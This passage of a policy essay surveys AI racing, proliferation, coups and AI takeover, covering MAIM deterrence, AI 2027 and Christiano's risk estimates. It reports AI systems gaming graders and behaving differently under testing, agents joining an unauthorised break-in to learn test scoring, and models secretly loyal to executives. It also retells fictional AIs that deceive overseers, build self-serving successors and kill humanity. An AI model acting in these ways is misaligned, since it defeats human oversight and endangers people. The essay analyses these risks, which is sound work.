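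In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development to let safety research catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, because the risk of an uncontrolled superintelligence can outweigh the benefit of winning. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers test whether the popular "prisoner's dilemma" label fits their own estimates of the chance of doom. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line and makes every policy choice look like a sprint. These objections weaken the claim that racing is inevitable, but they don't show that anyone has stopped racing.

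A little evidence also exists on how people behave in such contests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which paired volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to play unsafely if their opponent had just done so or if they had fallen behind. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so it is more a reason to run another experiment than a finding to rely on,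 and chief executives or generals may not behave as volunteers do in a game.

### How racing leads to spread

Competition gives companies reasons to release their technology and to guard it less closely. A company that fears losing customers releases its models early, to people it can't vet. Strict security slows researchers down, so a company in a hurry is tempted to delay it, which makes theft easier for a rival that wants to catch up. Companies that are behind also have less to lose by publishing their model weights, and a free model can win them users and undercut the leader's prices. People who download the weights can often remove the safeguards with further training.

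The cost of training a model falls even if every company guards its models well. Felix Choussat, whose essay series begins with *AI and Cheap Weapons*, calls the resulting spread "proliferation by default". He compares it to encryption, which governments once controlled as a strategic technology but which spread widely once computing became cheap. If training costs fall threefold each year, the rate MIRI's treaty drafters cite, a model that costs $100 million to train today could cost about $400,000 in five years. A group could then train its own model without stealing one or waiting for somebody to publish it.

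An arms race is less closely tied to the spread of the technology than this account suggests, because competitors also want to keep secrets from each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that physicists in several countries openly published important work on nuclear fission until American scientists began to conceal their results around 1940. A race run by governments might similarly make AI research more secretive and slow its spread for some years. Soviet spies obtained nuclear secrets, but only a state could build the factories needed to use them. A stolen AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb factory, though running the largest models takes a lot of hardware.

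Whether small groups get dangerous AI depends mostly on how cheap it becomes. Costs would still fall without a race, but more slowly, so competition mainly shortens the time governments have to prepare. Some specialists also doubt that small groups are the main concern. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance between states or mainly put destructive power in more hands.

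### Why cheap force weakens the state

To keep its monopoly on force, a government has to stop others from organising violence on a large scale, but it doesn't have to prevent every murder. It has always been helped by the fact that large-scale violence is hard to organise. An army needs money, training and the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom may desert, refuse an order or talk to the police. Rulers depend on cooperation too. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* recounts an old theory that armoured horsemen favoured autocracies, while guns gave power back to large numbers of ordinary people, because a knight in his castle could no longer reliably put down a peasant revolt.

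AI could supply both the expertise and the labour that large-scale violence has required. Choussat uses the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had plenty of money and wanted to kill on a much larger scale, but its members did not understand the weapons they were trying to make. An AI adviser might have filled that gap. Such advice would help less with nuclear weapons, which also need rare materials and heavy industry. The most worrying weapons are therefore those for which knowledge is the main obstacle. Companies may also give models the relevant skills unintentionally, while building them for medicine or software security.

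Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum made the general case in their book *The Future of Violence* (2015), before today's AI systems existed. They argued that biotechnology, computer networks and robotics let individuals threaten people far away and leave everyone more exposed to such attacks. They thought the state would still be necessary but would have to share more of the work of protection with private companies, which own many of the networks and products that attackers use.

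Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most extreme form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his example of "easy nukes", anybody can release nuclear energy with ordinary materials. Atomic bombs happen to be hard to build, but people did not know that until they did the research.

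He hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes, and no authority can reliably solve global problems. People's motives vary so much that at least a few people would cause destruction even if it greatly harmed them too. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of the paper, quotes his threshold for devastation, which is a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

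The variety of motives matters because even a tiny share of humanity is a lot of people. If one person in a million would use an easily made weapon of this kind, that would be about 8,000 people. Deterrence works poorly on those who are willing to die, and finding nearly all of the 8,000 would not be enough, because anyone missed could still use the weapon.

Bostrom thought that if such a technology exists, the world would need far more preventive policing and global governance, though he did not claim to know that one does. He imagined people wearing cameras and microphones so that the authorities could step in before an attack, and he recognised that a tyrant could use the same system. A long halt on AI would face the same difficulty once dangerous models became cheap to train.

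Recent wars provide some evidence that distance protects states less than it used to. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in cargo trucks and hit bombers as far away as Siberia, and Israel launched drones from inside Iran against its air defences. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* treats these attacks as a sign of what rebels, terrorists and even ordinary people could do with cheap AI drones. But capable states carried out both attacks with the help of large intelligence services. A small group could buy similar drones much more easily than it could plan such attacks, unless AI can do the planning too.

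### Collapse, surveillance or private protection

State collapse is most plausible where governments are already weak. The New Atlantis predicts that parts of the world will become grey zones, where a state exists in name but no longer provides security. Warlords might take over, or companies backed by a major power might govern, much as the Hudson's Bay Company once governed large parts of North America for Britain. The essay predicts that Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia will be able to adapt, but with a heavy loss of civil liberties. Some states may become much stronger as they respond to the threat.

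In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond describes how a free country could become a surveillance state. He expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare, because most people don't want to hurt anyone, but a few attackers can prompt new security rules for everyone. On 11 September 2001, 19 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people, and the security measures that followed largely remain. Hammond thinks the United States overreacted, and cites an estimate that fear of flying led to 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. So a free country could adopt this surveillance even if AI never gave small groups the power to bring down a state.

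Hammond expects that, by default, government in the United States will retreat and private protection will take its place. The constitution limits police searches, but airports, employers and gated communities can make monitoring a condition of entry. AI would make this monitoring cheap, and Hammond expects private organisations to adopt it faster than public agencies. In his scenario for the 2040s, many cities run themselves like companies, scan vehicles at checkpoints and test waste water for engineered germs. Most people who can't afford private security stay inside the city limits.

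He calls this informed speculation, and its dates deserve no more weight than that. It is also hard to reconcile with his own account of history. He argues that small jurisdictions tend to merge or fall to stronger neighbours, which is how Europe's kingdoms and principalities became nation states after the printing press. In his scenario, strong states use AI to conquer failed ones. Private protection might therefore be a temporary stage before large states return.

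In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberal democracy sits in a "narrow corridor" between a despotic state and one too weak to govern. They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A country could also have some of both problems, with a government that watches its citizens closely but can't protect them.

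### The case for openness

Supporters of openness also expect AI to spread, and mostly welcome it. They worry more about a government or company with AI that nobody else can match, because it could watch and coerce people without needing many others to cooperate. Wide access gives citizens and small countries some means to resist. Hammond, despite his fears of disorder, calls open-source AI "an essential check" on monopoly by the state or a few technology companies. Wide access also matters for security, because a hospital that can't afford the best AI still has to find the weak points in its software before criminals do.

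Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a more selective version of this position in 2023. He called it "d/acc", where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants society to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. If these made attacks much less effective, states would have less reason to watch everyone. In 2025, Buterin also supported building the means to cut the world's AI computing power sharply for a year or two in an emergency, so he does not reject all shared limits.

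Past experience gives this view some support. Computing has become roughly ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and attackers have not made the internet unusable. But *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* argues that peace has depended more on statecraft than on inventions. It grants that defensive technology is promising in AI and biology, if people plan carefully for how institutions will use it. A commenter on *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, another essay in Choussat's series, thinks defence will fail if too many people have AIs that can design cheap weapons of mass destruction. The commenter would rather keep the government's monopoly on force and make the government harder to seize in a coup.

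Openness probably helps defenders more in some fields than in others. A software company can repair a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers within days, although some owners will not install it. Even if an AI designed a vaccine in an afternoon, the vaccine would still have to go through factories and clinics while a new disease kept spreading. Hammond sees many options between licensing every model and publishing each one as soon as training ends. A company could, for example, hold back a model with dangerous biological skills until better defences were in place.

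## The case that one actor will seize power quickly

A company that holds back a dangerous model keeps it away from criminals but still has it. People who expect a seizure of power consider what could happen if such a model were far stronger than anything the rest of the world can use. A government that commands it might overpower other countries. A few company leaders, officials or military officers might use it to take over their own country. Or the AI might take control from everyone, including its owners.

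In each case, the danger begins with an intelligence explosion. Amadori and colleagues describe a common belief within the dominance doctrine that whoever automates AI research first, even by a narrow margin, will keep extending their lead. This holds only as long as rivals can't steal or copy what the leader has built.

### A state that overpowers its rivals

A government determined to dominate would next set its automated researchers to designing weapons. *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes billions of automated scientists fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. In his account, better sensors would find an enemy's missile submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile the enemy had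 left. The government could then strike with little harm to itself, or merely threaten to, and order every rival to shut down its AI programme so that none could catch up.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

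The war shows what better technology can do to a conventional army. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and it is much harder to say whether any technological lead would be enough against states that have them. The coalition had also spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them. An actor with a lead in AI would have to turn designs into working arsenals before its rivals caught up.

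*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, tries to estimate how long that would take. It notes that the United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the story, superintelligent managers guide every worker through the conversion, and output is on track to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year. No country has converted its factories that quickly, as the scenario acknowledges. If production took years, rivals would have time to respond, and the leader would have to rely on hacking and other attacks that need little hardware.

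### A small group that takes over its own country

People who plan a coup have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow had the army, the secret police and most of the Soviet government on their side, at least on paper. The coup collapsed within three days, after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, resign or warn somebody. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, that AI could remove this protection. Armies and ministries will have ordinary reasons to replace staff with AI, which may be cheaper, faster and better at the work. If those systems answer only to the head of state, he or she will no longer need anybody's consent.

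A parliament could object to that kind of open loyalty, but a secret loyalty is harder to oppose. The head of an AI company could train a model to behave perfectly in every test and then serve the company's head once the army had installed it. Since AI systems would by then be building their own successors, tampering with one model might affect every later one. The executives in *AI 2027* discuss a version of this, hiding instructions in the document that sets out the AI's goals. They hold back partly because they fear that their allies, or the AI, would betray them.

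Davidson and his co-authors also worry that a few people at the leading project might have exclusive access to systems that outdo any human expert at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. These people could put the equivalent of a huge staff to work on a plot without telling any colleagues. Courts, journalists and rival politicians would have only weaker models to help them detect it.

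The coup could take several forms. Plotters might turn military robots against their own government, or hack the systems that control the robots. They wouldn't need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed in barracks. An elected leader could move more slowly, using loyal AI to watch opponents, manage public opinion and weaken the courts until no one could remove him.

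Davidson and colleagues argue that companies should write rules that forbid their models to help with a coup, and enforce those rules even against their own executives. Companies should also let auditors search models for secret loyalties, protect the training process from tampering, and give several independent bodies access to their strongest systems. Governments, they propose, should decide in advance what officials may use AI for, supervise the leading projects closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that AI with a single hidden loyalty could not control them all.

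These measures would probably work better against a company boss than against a president, who would be in charge of enforcing many of them. Audits are limited because nobody can yet read a model's goals directly from its parameters. Sharing the strongest models also makes it harder to keep dangerous skills from terrorists, although a company could give a court or a parliamentary committee access without publishing anything.

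Some companies also train their models to refuse to help with a power grab. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks relying on this would be a mistake. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he points out that an AI on a classified network sees only what its users show it, whereas a human employee can go home, talk to the neighbours and read the news. The AI may therefore not know that it is taking part in a coup. Armed forces will also want systems that follow predictable rules, and Barak does not want an "AI Snowden" deciding which state secrets to leak.

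He would rather use AI to watch the people in power. An AI can find what officials tried to hide in a huge volume of documents, and its operators can wipe its memory afterwards, so a government could show it secrets it would never show a human inspector. But legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check, and unless they catch up, the officials with the most to hide will also have the best AI tools.

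A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, because they have pushed aside the humans who might have kept it in check. If the AI has aims of its own, the plotters may only have made those aims easier for it to achieve.

### The argument for a democratic lead

Some people who accept that superintelligence will give someone a decisive advantage conclude that democracies should secure that advantage. Aschenbrenner reaches this view largely by ruling out the alternatives, starting with a treaty. He thinks governments would take the risks of superintelligence seriously only once they understood its power, and by then they would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted to break out of the treaty and would fear that the other was about to. He points to climate treaties, which he thinks have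 gone poorly even though they address a far easier problem.

Aschenbrenner is just as worried about proliferation. The cost of causing a given amount of destruction has fallen, and he expects superintelligence to speed this up. American officials believe that North Korea has a biological weapons programme but only a limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. Aschenbrenner asks what would happen if it stole a superintelligence and could put millions of AI biologists to work. In his view, only a country with a commanding lead could make everyone else accept limits on who has such systems.

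A lead would also give a country time to work on safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or put much of its computing power into alignment research, and still be ahead. With a two-month lead, it would probably keep racing and hope nothing went wrong. Aschenbrenner's last reason is what a dictator could do with the same technology. Robotic police and soldiers would never mutiny, and good enough lie detectors would find every dissident, so a dictatorship that might once have fallen could last indefinitely.

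Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a similar strategy, which he called an "entente", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines away from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported it. As the coalition grew, its remaining opponents would do better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

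Aschenbrenner says that this approach worked for nuclear weapons, when the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. The history only partly supports this. American power helped hold the arrangement together, but the Soviet Union helped draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a large arsenal of its own. The treaty came from an agreement between two rivals, each able to destroy the other, that no more countries should get nuclear weapons. It is at least as good a precedent for a deal between Washington and Beijing as for American dominance.

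The plan also depends on a lasting lead. In 2024, Aschenbrenner considered American companies well ahead but so badly protected that China could easily steal their methods. He noted that Chinese chips were only two to three times worse for their price than Nvidia's, and that in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how his forecasts have held up, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, which is a problem for a plan that depends on a coalition.

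### Legitimacy, accountability and war

Most people live outside the countries that would lead such a coalition and would have no vote on what it did. Amodei's version at least offers them something in return. But a country that signs because it would otherwise face a superior army hasn't meaningfully consented. If the coalition governed badly, outsiders could not remove it, which is the danger Bostrom saw in a singleton.

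Citizens inside the coalition might not have much more control. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with robot soldiers could never be overthrown, but the same is true of an elected leader who has them and refuses to leave office. He recognises that whoever has this power will find it very hard not to use it, and hopes that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the people who wrote their constitution. But the constitution's checks depend on judges, officials and soldiers who can say no, and AI might replace many of them. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups" in the winning country, in which an engineer or a hacker could plant a back door in the AI system and gain control of everything it runs.

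Barak accepts part of the case for a democratic lead. He wants the United States and its allies to keep their edge because he thinks a world dominated by China under its present government would not be free. He also wants several AI companies to keep competing and ordinary citizens to have strong models. His position suggests that democracies could stay ahead without one of them, or one group within it, gaining the power to overrule everyone else. It would not satisfy people who think only overwhelming force can stop the spread of dangerous AI.

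The most immediate objection is that other countries will react. A government that expects a rival to disarm it next year has a reason to attack before then, and it will have plenty of warning if the rival publicly announces its plan to win. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in the past five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. But states sometimes let a rival gain a dangerous advantage. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union later accepted its own dissolution without a major war.

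The state didn't expect to be powerless for ever in either case, so AI may provoke a stronger reaction. A threatened government might also sabotage its rival's data centres instead of going to war, and some strategists hope the fear of sabotage will hold everyone back. Supporters of a democratic lead can answer that China may build superintelligence whatever America does. That is a good reason not to fall behind, but it doesn't show that seeking decisive dominance is safer than stopping at rough equality.

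Martin compared these dangers in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*. He considered it fairly implausible that one ideology would use a lead in AI to impose itself permanently on the world, partly because totalitarian states are rare. He rated a catastrophic war as both more plausible and more severe. He acknowledges that these ratings come from intuition, but if they are roughly right, an attempt to win is more likely to start a disastrous war than to end in either side's lasting rule.

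### When AI is the one that takes over

A lead in AI does little to help a country that can't control the systems it has built. On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, later served as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In an interview a week later, he was careful to say that he was speaking as a private citizen.

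Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do now. Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano also said an American president who wanted to stop the systems would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, either in the transition or soon afterwards, if nobody could keep the environment habitable. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible.

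In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano estimated the risk of a takeover over the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and at significantly more than 10% if companies went ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. These figures are consistent, since a 50% chance over three years is about 20% a year if the risk is constant. They also imply that he is pessimistic about alignment. If only a superintelligence could take over, he must think that one built at full speed next year would have at least a 30% chance of doing so that year.

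Constantin reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that Christiano gave the speed of recent progress as one of his reasons, pointing to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Mathematics doesn't give anyone the experience needed to run or overthrow a country, but Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could end up with abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with it.

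He also doubts that training gives AI the goals its makers want. Field's report on the lectures, *'Sock puppets'* (2026), describes the worry that training rewards a model for scoring well, whether or not it has helped anyone, so it learns to game the grading. Models can also tell when somebody is testing them and adjust their behavior, so a good test result is less reassuring. Christiano told Patel that better grading should help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

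Christiano thinks poor security would make it very risky to slow down at that point. Constantin reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, far enough to take most of their work on algorithms. If a company paused because its AI was behaving strangely, a rival state could steal the model and carry on. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training methods now, until they can protect them, which he thinks would take at least several months and perhaps a year. Aschenbrenner made much the same complaint about security two years earlier, but concluded that America had to win.

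Christiano admits that few people share his view on stopping, and experts disagree enormously about the danger itself. Amadori and colleagues quote estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI that range from 0% for Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, to over 95% for the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano's numbers are a well-informed judgement that can't be checked against the historical record. His point about security is easier to test, and it matters even to people who think his odds are far too high.

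### How a takeover could look peaceful

Christiano expects an AI takeover to be more confusing than the seizure of power by force that people know from films. Gibbs, in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026), quotes him as saying that an AI could recruit human allies and play off people with conflicting goals. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. Many would side with the AI, believing they had good democratic reasons.

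*AI 2027* develops this case in two endings. Both begin in late 2027, when a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. A joint committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the first ending, the committee keeps Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 is charming and gives excellent advice, and officials soon accept nearly everything it recommends. It breaks the rules only when it is almost certain no one will find out. *AI 2027* puts the last moment when people could plausibly have kept control in December 2027, when growth is booming and politics are friendlier.

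The American and Chinese AIs then each persuade their own country's army to build new weapons by citing the other side's. In 2029, the AIs negotiate a peace treaty under which both countries replace them with a jointly designed system. That system is meant to care about everyone, but the treaty is actually a bargain between the two AIs. People enjoy cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and those who still warn of disaster look foolish. The AI first uses force in mid-2030, two and a half years after humans had lost. It kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

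In the second ending, the committee slows down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and eventually build a superintelligence that actually follows instructions. Meanwhile, the president takes over the computing power of five trailing American companies, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. Control passes to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. Its members must jointly approve changes to the AI's goals and can read each other's conversations with it, so none can easily plot against the rest.

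These rules protect the members from one another but give everyone else much less protection. During the 2028 election, a candidate demands that Congress take charge of the AI. The vice president replies that Congress is too slow, and most voters accept this. The Chinese AI has never cared about China and secretly betrays its masters to the American AI. In 2030, pro-democracy protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the two AIs have planned for years. A world government follows, under the United Nations' name but controlled by the United States.

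The happier ending thus includes all the forms of seizure, with almost no fighting: a state overrules its rivals, a small committee has more power than its own country's voters, and an AI betrays the government that built it. AI 2027 presents both endings as forecasts and recommends neither. When it was published, its authors' median dates for such powerful AI ranged from 2028 to 2035, so the story's timeline was near the early end of what they expected.

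Other parts of the story have also become less certain. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, puts two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain, because several companies were by then competing for the lead. With three labs this close, it is much harder for one AI to win everyone's trust before another can expose it, unless the AIs make a deal with each other.

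Barak finds the scenario more realistic than stories in which one machine suddenly escapes, but less likely than he once might have. He says today's models cheat and cut corners on their tasks but don't secretly pursue unrelated plans. As long as that is true, one AI can monitor another without the two conspiring. He wrote this in July 2026. That month, hundreds of AI agents joined in an unauthorised break-in during a test, apparently to learn how it was scored. The motive fits his description, but the agents' cooperation makes it harder to rely on AI monitors.

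Barak also expects to see warning signs if the world is heading for a takeover. In *AI 2027*, the committee has plenty of these signs. It votes six to four to carry on in one ending, and by the same margin to slow down in the other.

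## The case that rival powers will keep each other in check

Some strategists expect that somebody would stop an attempt to seize power in time. They think the most likely future is one in which several armed powers distrust each other, sign no comprehensive treaty, keep order at home and prevent any one of them from winning. The Cold War followed this pattern, contrary to Russell's forecast. Some of these strategists think fear of sabotage will maintain the balance, while others think it will last because armies and economies adopt new technology slowly.

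### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known version of this argument comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. If the United States began a crash programme to build superintelligence, China would be in danger if the Americans lost control of their system and at their mercy if they kept it. China would therefore have a reason to sabotage the programme in either case, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

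A threatened state could start gently and do more if its rival carried on. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of such an escalation ladder:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and break into their phones and offices.
2. Saboteurs steal the model's weights, quietly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or their power plants, and delete code.
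4. Armed forces strike the data centres or power plants.
5. The state attacks many data centres at once, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Those who expect rival powers to keep each other in check doubt that anyone would need missiles to stop a competing AI project. One unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and training runs fail so often that sabotage could be mistaken for bad luck. Christiano's account of the recent break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic supports them on this point. A government could build its data centre underground, but that would take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

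For MAIM to work, each state has to see what the others are building, all of them have to know which projects would provoke an attack, and the attacks have to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, put data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. Inspections would help states avoid attacking sites that only run consumer services. Governments would also have to keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, who might not be deterred by the threat of attack. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will push states towards verification and eventually towards a slow, jointly supervised effort to build superintelligence.

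### Red lines and blind spots

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, sets out seven conditions for deterrence. It must be impossible to reach the forbidden goal without crossing a red line. The side making the threat must be able to monitor and explain that line, and must have the means and the will to carry out the threat. The damage must outweigh the gain, and the side under threat must take gains and losses into account. Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's biggest problem.

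Hendrycks would set the threshold for an attack at fully automated AI research. But companies approach that point gradually, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering. A government could keep taking small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. Inspections might reveal how close a rival was to the threshold, but MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to get rivals to accept inspections, and that threat is weak without the information inspections would provide.

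Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An AI developer whose training run was sabotaged could return to the last good copy of the model. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects and both carry on more slowly, though he admits that the sample is small. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. A rival could threaten worse damage, such as attacks on unrelated targets, but that would bring both countries closer to war.

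Even a state with excellent weapons might strike at the wrong time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. They might also miss a real breakthrough. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its American rivals, and senior officials from two administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold worries that each side will feel pressure to strike first because it knows the other may act on bad information.

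In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM does not need a clear culprit or a guaranteed counterattack, because it works by disabling a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They add that a state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting itself.

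Hendrycks and Khoja's example suits an attack that everybody notices. A power grid failure is obvious within minutes, but outsiders might not know for months that a company's AIs no longer needed human researchers. They are more convincing when they say that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a good defence of their advice, but it gives less support to the forecast that the balance will hold, because a war started by mistake would end the balance whoever was to blame.

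Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether sabotage is necessary. They argue that the two countries are probably only months apart in AI, so neither may be able to gain a decisive advantage, and the balance might hold without sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a gap of months into an enormous one.

### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

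Other strategists want to make a first strike less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop answers to an adversary's new weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

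Hardening data centres conflicts directly with MAIM, which needs them to stay vulnerable. A country that hardens its sites may only want to survive an attack, but its rival could think it is preparing a bid to dominate. Mueller argues in the essays from Perry World House and RAND that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI affect stability even when those beliefs are wrong. Resilience has the advantage that a government can start on it alone. RAND also suggested in July 2026 that a country that loses the race to advanced AI might pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and disruption that follow. If countries expected this, the one in the lead would have less reason to take risks to get there first, and its rivals would have less reason to panic.

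### If adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a less alarming reason to expect a balance of power in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay before capable AI models change the economy, especially in work where mistakes can kill. If they are right, a country whose laboratories were a few months ahead would gain little power before others caught up.

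Military equipment also takes a long time to produce. The US Navy formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Rendall and colleagues report a similar argument from sceptics of rapid change, who point out that even the most brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production.

By late 2026, the many new mathematical results showed that AI's abilities were not advancing slowly. Anyone who had taken Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a reason to expect slow progress in the laboratory should have changed their mind. But the results are weak evidence of how fast an army or a hospital will change, because people can use a proof without rebuilding a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about adoption could still be right.

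The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI research. The companies that build the best tools are also their first users, and they need few outside approvals to adopt them. If automated research can lead to superintelligence inside a few data centres, slow adoption everywhere else will not prevent it.

Slow adoption can also hurt the side that relies on existing defences. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI speeds up science, an adversary may find ways to defeat a deterrent faster than its owner can modify it. A submarine fleet meant to serve until late in the century would be hard to redesign every two years.

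### Whether one winner is only easier to imagine

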